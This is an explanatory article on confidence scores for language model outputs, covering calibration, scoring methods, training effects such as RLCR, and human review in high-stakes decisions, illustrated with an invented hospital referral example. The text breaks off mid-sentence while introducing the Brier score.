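# Confidence scores for language model outputs and human review in high-stakes decisions

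## What a confidence score is and what it is meant to do

A confidence score is an estimate, given as a number or phrase, of how likely a particular output of a language model is to be correct. A hospital that uses a model to sort letters, or a lender that uses one to read loan applications, can use the scores to decide which outputs staff should check before anyone acts on them. The scores can also help those staff judge how far to rely on each output.

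A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each probability concerns a single token given the ones before it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that no quantity that arises during generation gives the probability that the answer as a whole is correct. For example, a high probability on the word "routine" means that the word is a likely continuation of the text, which is related to, but not the same as, "routine" being the right label.

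Readers also cannot tell from tone alone whether an answer is correct, because models often state factual errors in an authoritative tone, as Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) note in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Somebody therefore has to construct a score, for instance by combining the token probabilities, asking the model how sure it is, or training a second program on answers that people have already checked.

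### Sorting and advising

Organisations use the finished score in two ways. The first is sorting, in which they choose a threshold and send every output that scores below it to a person. The rest go through without review, and their share of the total is called the coverage. Without a score, according to Alves and Vermeersch, an organisation can either act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or send every answer to a reviewer and handle only as many as the reviewers have time to check.

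How much reading this saves depends on the score. *Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on scoring models whose internals are closed to inspection, reports that with its scorer, between 27% and 35% of answers could go out without review, with 90% of those answers correct. In a helpdesk scenario where reviewers read the lowest-scoring answers first, they still had to examine 79% of responses to bring the system to 95% accuracy, so the score saved them about a fifth of the reading.

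Some systems decide which cases need human review without using a single confidence score. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes classifiers that output a set of possible labels, guaranteed to include the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set contains only one label, and a person chooses if it contains several.

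When a confidence score is used to advise, the person sees it and weighs the output by it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage, while a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the decision. The score is meant to help the doctor treat a 0.55 differently from a 0.98. A review co-written by Jonker and Tielman lists confidence scores, explanations and other cues among the means designers have used to achieve appropriate trust in AI systems. Yona and colleagues see expressed doubt as an invitation to verify, look for another source or use one's own judgement. Whether people do so has to be tested, and Sterz and colleagues described the benefits of adding confidence scores as inconsistent.

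One system can use the score both to sort outputs and to advise the people reviewing them, since the clerk who receives a low-scoring letter may also see the score printed beside it. Sorting mostly requires that the doubtful outputs score lowest. When the score is used to advise a person, the number itself must be accurate, because someone who reads 0.7 will take it to mean that the output has a seven in ten chance of being right.

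### An example: referral letters

The following example is invented and recurs in later sections. A hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a week. A model labels each letter urgent or routine and gives it one of four confidence scores.

| Score | Letters | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 120 | 72 | 48 | 60% |
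| 0.55 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| All letters | 1,000 | 842 | 158 | 84.2% |

Real scores are usually messier than this, and a real hospital would not know the "right" column until someone checked the letters by hand. The table also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but their effects differ. A routine label on an urgent letter can delay treatment, while an urgent label on a routine letter takes an early appointment from someone else.

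### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its outputs are correct, so that 80% of all outputs scored 0.8 are correct. The hospital's model is calibrated in its top band, where 95% of the labels are right. In the other three bands, its scores are too high by 5, 10 and 5 percentage points.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The hospital's model does fairly well here, since the share of right labels falls with every step down the table. The 200 lowest-scoring letters contain 88 of the wrong labels, while 200 letters picked at random would contain about 32 on average.

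A calibrated score does not necessarily discriminate between good and bad answers. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that scores every answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting, because a threshold below 0.6 lets every answer through and one above 0.6 sends every answer to a person. The score is also little help to a reviewer, because it reflects only the model's overall accuracy and nothing specific to the answer under review.

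The opposite case is less serious. Suppose the hospital's supplier subtracted 0.3 from every score in the table. Calibration would be terrible, but the order of the letters would not change, and the hospital could sort exactly as well as before by lowering its threshold by the same amount. A rule fitted on checked outputs can stretch or shift scores until they match observed accuracy. As Alves and Vermeersch note, a rule of that kind that preserves the order cannot repair poor discrimination. (The formulas for both properties belong with the methods of testing a score.)

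Their own experiment shows the problem in a real model. They asked a small model, with two billion parameters, to state its confidence in its answers, and compared those scores with the output of a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal state. The stated scores were much better calibrated, differing from the observed accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, against 22 for the classifier. But they took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and nearly every answer passed a threshold of 0.5. Of the answers that passed, 82% were correct, compared with about 80% of all answers. With the same threshold on the classifier's scores, 95% of the answers that passed were correct, and 76% of all correct answers passed. The experiment used one small model and almost only reading-comprehension questions, so the same figures should not be expected elsewhere.

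Other models can have the same mismatch between calibration and discrimination. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time, with discrimination in the range that published studies report. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. In a hospital or a benefits office, those correct answers would go to a human reviewer.

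### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust here means a person's belief that the output or the system is correct, and reliance means acting on the output. The distinction goes back to research on autopilots and factory controls, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A clerk with 200 letters to get through in one afternoon may have to do this. So a survey in which reviewers report healthy scepticism does not show that they catch mistakes.

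Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. At the hospital, a clerk who leaves "routine" on an urgent letter over-relies, and a clerk who changes a correct "urgent" to "routine" under-relies.

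We learn little about the model's influence from the clerk's agreement with it if the clerk would have called the letter routine anyway. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise their decision.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of it, in which the output becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is one of several causes of over-reliance. Another is lack of knowledge: a clerk who reads a letter carefully may still miss the signs of a rare disease and accept a wrong output, and telling that clerk to be more vigilant will not help. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "automation bias", and the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people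 who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of it.

### Four conditions

A confidence score can reduce the number of errors that reach the outside world only if four conditions hold. The score must track correctness, the threshold must send the right cases to a reviewer, and the reviewer must both interpret the score correctly and be able to detect the error.

A buyer cannot infer the quality of a model's confidence scores from the quality of its answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) showed this in a small test of the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly.

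The threshold limits how many errors review can catch, however good the reviewers are. If the hospital sends every letter that scores below 0.80 to a clerk, the clerk receives 200 letters, 88 of them with wrong labels. The other 70 wrong labels go through unread, including 30 with a score of 0.95. A higher threshold would send more of them to the clerk, who would then have more letters to read. The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

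The score is easy to misread. A clerk who takes 0.70 at face value expects three in ten labels with that score to be wrong, but in this hospital four in ten are. Another clerk might think 0.70 measures how urgent the letter is, when it estimates how likely the label is to be right. The AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly.

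Then the reviewer has to find the mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, treats this step separately from flagging. In its main case, software flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and reviewers successfully correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. Together, the two steps fix 64% of detectable errors, and failed corrections still take up review time. Those rates are assumptions, not measurements, but the share of errors fixed depends on both. If the hospital's clerk also corrects 80% of the wrong labels that arrive, about 70 of the 158 mistakes disappear and about 88 remain.

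How realistic 80% is depends on the task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that when a general-purpose model does the analysis itself, a reviewer can identify an error only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out independently. On this view, meaningful review uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. The argument seems strong for a long intelligence assessment and weaker for a referral letter, which a clinician can reread. Sorting cases by score partly answers it, since reviewers need to redo the work only for cases below the threshold, but this depends on how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones.

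A person who detects an error may still be unable to do anything about it. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Sterz and colleagues also list four conditions, but theirs all concern the person: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The knowledge condition largely overlaps with reading the score and spotting the error. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which a person can lose if the job is dull enough. A clerk whose corrections never reach the booking system lacks the power to change the outcome, even if every correction is right.

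### What makes a decision high-stakes

A failure in any of these steps matters more when the decision is high-stakes. The stakes depend on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the affected person can contest it.

Canada's federal government uses severity and reversibility to score automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for departments that automate administrative decisions, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It assigns each system one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, based on its effects on matters such as rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. Earlier wording from the Secretariat described decisions with little impact as "reversible and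 brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

The Canadian scheme requires departments to offer a way to challenge decisions at every impact level, and this recourse process counts as a mitigation in the questionnaire. Recourse deserves more weight when confidence scores determine which cases people review, because nobody reads most of the cases. When a wrong output has a high score, the affected person may be the only one who could notice. A loan applicant who receives a refusal with reasons can dispute them, but a patient whose urgent letter the model has labelled routine sees only an appointment date some months away and has no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

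## Getting a confidence score from a language model

The hospital in the example already has a score for every letter, but a real hospital would have to produce these scores. The five common methods differ in how much access the customer needs to the model's internals and in how much extra computing they require. In the table, a call is one request to a model.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | What it measures |
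|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each generated token | None | How likely the model was to write these words |
| Probability of "true" | Probability of one token in a second call | One short call | How strongly the model favours "true" for a given answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a few hundred if the model first reasons about its doubts | What the model writes when asked how sure it is |
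| Agreement among samples | Text only | Often five to twenty more answers, plus comparisons | How consistently the model gives the same meaning |
| Trained estimator | Graded answers and, for some versions, the model's internal activations | A small calculation or a run of a second model, after training | How far the answer resembles earlier ones that were right |

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If it wrote "urgent" and that token had a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. The model computes this number anyway, though some developers do not share it with customers. The method suits labels and multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token and the options are mutually exclusive.

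Free text is harder to score because there are many ways to write the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that divides its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". If the split is roughly even, neither sentence scores much above a half, even though nearly all of the model's probability is on Paris being the capital.

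Longer answers also tend to score lower, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. A long correct answer can easily score below a short wrong one. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the ten-token and thirty-token sentences the same score. Kuhn and colleagues remark that this has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. Averaging also gives the word "the" as much weight as the name of a drug.

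Adding up the probabilities of all the sentences that express a claim would give the probability that the model makes the claim, but not the probability that the claim is true. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will repeat it nearly every time, with high token probabilities.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The working has usually settled the answer by then, so the answer tokens get high probabilities whether or not the working was sound. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy over bands of scores, was 0.36. The scores still ranked the answers fairly well. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly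 chosen wrong one, was 0.72, the best of the seven methods compared. On mathematics problems the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) proposes getting the score from a second call to the model. The software sends the question and the model's answer back to the model, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence score. The many possible wordings of the answer no longer matter, because they all lead to the same one-word verdict.

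The same model writes the answer and judges it, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both. Showing the model some alternative answers first lets it compare them with the one it is judging. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested a version with alternative answers and a few worked examples in the prompt. This version's average AUROC was 0.698, and it seemed to improve as models got larger.

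### Stated confidence

The software can also ask the model for a percentage, a number from 0 to 10 or a phrase from a fixed list. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. This method works with any model that returns text. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text, and the figure need not match the probabilities behind the answer.

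Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the confidence stated by chat models trained with human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later results have been less favourable to stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and asked each model how confident it was in each of the four options. With the models in their usual chat format, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 for the stated percentages and from 0.11 to 0.42 for the probabilities of the option letters. The option-letter probabilities were better calibrated than the stated percentages in all six models, and so was the probability of "true".

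The test design accounts for some of this difference. The probabilities of four option letters cannot add up to more than one, but a model that rates each option in turn can give all four a confidence of 90%. Even so, a model that does this is not much use for checking answers.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, even with identical instructions. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary. One way to detect them is to sample several answers and check whether they agree.

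Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures the agreement between meanings. Suppose the hospital's system asks the model which condition the family doctor suspects, and samples five answers:

- "Melanoma"
- "Suspected melanoma"
- "The doctor is worried about melanoma"
- "Basal cell carcinoma"
- "An infected cyst"

A second program compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Here it forms three groups, with three answers, one answer and one answer. Writing *p(c)* for the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

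SE = −Σ *p(c)* ln *p(c)* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

If all five answers had meant melanoma, the entropy would have been 0. Five different diagnoses would have given ln 5, or about 1.61. A program that compared only the wording would also have given 1.61 here, since no two answers are identical. Entropy falls as agreement rises and is not a probability, so the hospital would still need a rule fitted on checked answers to turn 0.95 into a confidence score. A cruder alternative is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.6.

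The calculation above only counts answers, so it works for models that return nothing but text. The original version weights each group by the token probabilities of its members. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

Most of the computation goes into generating the extra answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough, and Farquhar and colleagues used ten, which takes roughly ten times as much computation per question. Comparing the answers adds little because a much smaller model can do it. In a check against 300 answers that people had grouped by hand, the small model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

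In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The models were from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters. The probability a model assigns to "true" worked better in larger models, so it may perform as well as semantic entropy in current ones.

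The program can group answers wrongly. In one example from the same experiments, it separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, and so reported doubt where there was hardly any. More seriously, sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model has never learned that a certain symptom is alarming, it will label the letter "routine" in all five samples. The entropy is then zero, so the letter goes through without anyone reading it.

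### Estimators trained on graded answers

An organisation that has already checked a few thousand outputs can train a second program to predict which new ones are right. The program's input can be the text of the question and answer, or the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. The organisation can use activations only if it runs the model itself or the supplier gives access to them.

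Damani and colleagues tried both a text classifier and a probe with a model of seven billion parameters. The text classifier was also a model of that size, so producing and scoring each answer required running two large models. On questions like those in its training data, it had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. The probe, a linear formula applied to the activations in the last layer, needed much less computation and had an ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55. The classifier that Alves and Vermeersch fitted to a small model's internal state separated right from wrong answers well, so the value of activations probably depends a good deal on the model and the task.

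Trained estimators are less reliable on material that differs from their training data. When Damani and colleagues tested the text classifier on six other question sets, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 and its AUROC fell to 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar decline in their trained classifier. A hospital that trains an estimator on dermatology letters should check it again before using it on cardiology letters.

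### Long answers and agents

A single score for a long answer is hard to interpret because some of its claims may be right and others wrong. Suppose a summary of a patient's history contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is correct is about 60%. A reviewer who sees only the average score of 0.95 could miss this, and would need a score for each claim to know which one to look up.

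Farquhar and colleagues scored claims in short biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They had a model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and they computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Averaging over the questions gave a score for the claim. They compared answers to questions rather than regenerated sentences because a new sentence might be about the person's career when the old one was about family. On 150 claims that people had labelled true or false, this method ranked errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needs many more model calls. A summary with ten claims and two questions for each would need 60 extra answers, plus the calls that split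 the text and compare the results.

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by looking up a patient, searching for free appointments and booking one. Each tool call that changes something needs a score before the software carries it out, because a score on the agent's final message would come after the booking was made. A call is correct only if it uses the right tool with the right details at that point in the task. The system could sample the next call several times without running any of the samples, and count how many name the same patient and clinic. This should be easier than comparing prose, because a call has fixed fields. Averaging token probabilities over the whole call would hide a low probability on the patient's number, because most of a call is routine syntax that the model writes with near certainty.

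Agreement at one step also says little if an earlier step went wrong. An agent that opened the record of the wrong John Smith may then make a series of perfectly consistent calls about him. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, dealt with a similar dependence between the steps of a model's written reasoning. One of their measures carries earlier doubt forward. With *q<sub>i</sub>* as the confidence in step *i* alone, the running confidence is

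*p<sub>i</sub>* = δ*q<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − δ)*p<sub>i−1</sub>*,

where δ sets how much the latest step counts. Another of their measures restarts the model from the same point ten times and records how many continuations are consistent with the original step. They did this for at most 20 steps per answer, with up to 200 tokens per continuation. That can still add up to 40,000 tokens for one answer, which few organisations would pay for on every case.

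### How training changes the score

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. The less probability the model gave to the text that came next, the more the training penalises it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If the model gave too much probability overall to the strings it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so successful training removes the excess. The argument covers only one dividing line between likely and unlikely strings, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with the argument, since the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

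A calibrated pretrained model can still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model must get a certain share of facts wrong when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to make up at least about 20% of birthdays.

After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier research for why this harms calibration. Reward models often give higher scores to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. The training can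 also concentrate the language model's probability on the preferred answer, leaving less for alternatives that may be right.

One experiment compared the pretrained and finished versions of the same six models. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19. It rose further, to 0.22, when the questions were in the chat format that ordinary users get. The comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so it does not show how much of the increase in calibration error came from human feedback.

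Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way. The tenth gave some credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a passable answer with invented details.

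Their remedy is to announce a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% likely to be right does better to abstain. The incentive is plain enough from the arithmetic. How much of the overconfidence in finished models comes from it is harder to say, because developers do not necessarily train on the same scores that they publish.

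Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they trained a model with exactly this kind of reward, one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. After training, the model had 63% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. We would expect these results from a model that always gives near-certain confidence scores, since it is wrong in 37% of cases and its scores do not distinguish those cases from the rest. Its ECE on this task was higher before training, at 0.53, but only because the model was less accurate then. On six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

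### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *z* equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence receives −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 receives −0.04. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and this maximum is *p*². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the probability that it is correct.

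The choice of a squared penalty (known as the Brier score) matters. Forecasters also use a logarithmic penalty, which rewards honest probabilities too but has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right gets an expected 0.5 for correctness minus an expected penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a reward of 0, so the model would do better on hard questions by writing nonsense.

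On the task it was trained for, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, with 62.1% accuracy against 63.0% for ordinary training. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The written analysis helped, but most of the improvement came from the reward. With the reward alone, the ECE on the original task was 0.09, and answers averaged 113 tokens instead of 249. Adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

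The improvement only partly carried over to new kinds of question. On the six other question sets the ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but still too high to take the scores at face value. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The total stayed close to 1 on the familiar task but exceeded 1 on new ones, so the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers.

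### Models that start out too sure

A reward of this kind can only act on the scores that the model writes during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from each of three recent reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated scores were below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

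Training a language model with rewards to give better confidence scores can be slow when the model rarely writes the right score. Suppose the model chooses from a fixed list of scores and writes score *i* with probability π<sub>*i*</sub>. Training then pushes the model towards or away from that score in proportion to π<sub>*i*</sub> × (*u<sub>i</sub>* − *J*), where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the expected reward for writing it and *J* is the model's current average reward. If the right score for a question is 0.3 but the model writes it once in a thousand answers, the push towards 0.3 is only a thousandth of the difference in reward.

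When Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with RLCR, the calibration error fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model seemed to be switching between a few commonly used scores until the average was right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR can still help tell right answers from wrong ones, as the trained model had an average AUROC of 0.82 across their eight mathematics tests, compared with 0.72 before training.

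CalibSFT spreads out the model's confidence scores before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target score halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model is right 30 times out of 50, its correct answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, which keeps the average target at 0.6. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at every target value. It learns to write low scores after its wrong answers, but not to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

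Starting RLCR from this point lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC rose by four and two percentage points respectively, and four other reinforcement-learning methods also improved. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning did less well, with an AUROC of 0.61 on other subjects, compared with 0.66 for the original model. The work is from September 2026 and used small models, so it is not yet known whether the largest models have the same problem to the same degree.

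### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format affects stated confidence in another way. A chat system stores a conversation as messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer in the assistant's message in one condition, as if the model had written it, and in the user's message in the other.

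All six models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared in the assistant's message, whichever way the researchers asked. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. It varied widely between models (for stated percentages, it was 35 points in one and 1.5 in another), so an organisation would have to measure it for the model it uses. The researchers tested all four options of each question, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the effect comes from where the answer appears in the conversation, even if the model did not produce it.

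A system that asks for confidence in a second call may get better-calibrated scores if it puts the model's answer into the user's message and asks about it there. This requires no retraining and only text access to the model. Calibration was better with this method in all six models, although for some combinations of model and question format the gain was too small to be statistically reliable.

### When stated and internal confidence diverge

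Stated confidence might be useful even when it is badly calibrated, if it follows a signal inside the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 open models and ten tasks in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. On eight of the tasks, they compared the model's stated score, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A correlation that weak is of little help to a hospital deciding which letters to check, because it has to sort them individually.

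Chat models' stated confidence follows their internal probabilities poorly, partly because both are high nearly all the time, which leaves little variation to compare. Their stated scores were also worse calibrated than those of pretrained models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 against 0.19. Changing the prompt did not help much. Putting praise or criticism before the question raised stated confidence but did not make it follow the internal probabilities any better.

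A model may not use phrases such as "it is likely" consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses a phrase such as "perhaps" consistently, but for a different level of confidence than people do. They estimated the model's internal confidence in a sentence containing such a phrase by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it. They then averaged these estimates for each phrase within each of 11 question sets, for 13 models.

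Within one set, the average confidence associated with a phrase predicted the model's internal confidence fairly well, with an average error of 0.11 for GPT-5. That error rose to 0.26 when the averages were applied to a different set, and all 13 models did worse across sets than within them. Most models seemed to rank the phrases in a similar order across sets, but much of that similarity came from the contrast between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded the unhedged sentences. A rule that sends every output containing "probably" to a clerk may therefore work for one type of letter but fail for another.

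These comparisons depend on how internal confidence is measured, and different measures give different results. Gani and colleagues applied three measures, based on activations, token probabilities and repeated sampling, to the same written reasoning. By the first two, the wording of a distilled DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters matched its internal confidence better than the larger QwQ-32B's did. By repeated sampling, QwQ-32B did slightly better. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence in its reasoning steps was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the measure. Only 11% of its final answers were correct, though the three scales are not strictly comparable and confidence in a step is not the same as confidence in the final answer.

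## Testing and correcting the score

How well a score works depends on the method, the model and the kind of question, so an organisation has to test it on its own task before relying on it. To do this, people check a sample of outputs by hand and compare their findings with the scores.

### Collecting checked outputs

At the hospital, clinicians would grade a sample of letters as urgent or routine, preferably without seeing the model's label, since a grader who has just read "routine" may be inclined to agree. The sample should come from letters the hospital receives, because results on a published test set may not apply to them. It also has to include letters with high scores, because the hospital would learn nothing about the 800 letters above 0.80 if it looked only at those its clerks already review.

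A random sample of 100 letters would contain about 60 from the top band and only eight from the bottom one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends sampling within each band of scores. The hospital could check 100 letters from every band and weight each result by the band's share of all letters. The 95% margin of error for the share of correct labels would then be about 4 percentage points in the top band and 10 in the bottom one. The calculations below use all 1,000 letters from the example, so they avoid this problem.

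### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct outputs (vertical axis) against the score (horizontal axis), with one point for each band. Calibrated bands lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it. The hospital's top band lies on the diagonal and the other three lie below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

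ECE = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) × |*acc<sub>b</sub>* − *conf<sub>b</sub>*|,

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of outputs in band *b*, *N* is the total number, *acc<sub>b</sub>* is the share of correct outputs in the band and *conf<sub>b</sub>* is its mean score.

| Score | Share of letters | Share right | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
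| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| All letters | 1.00 | 0.842 | | 0.026 |

The hospital's ECE is 0.026, so a score is off by 2.6 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the gap, but the hospital can find it by subtracting the overall accuracy from the mean score, which gives 0.868 − 0.842 = 0.026. This equals the ECE only because no band is underconfident.

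A constant score of 0.842 would bring the ECE to zero, though it would be useless for sorting, like the constant 0.6 described earlier.

### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score, which RLCR uses as its penalty in training, looks at each output separately. With *q<sub>i</sub>* as the score of output *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

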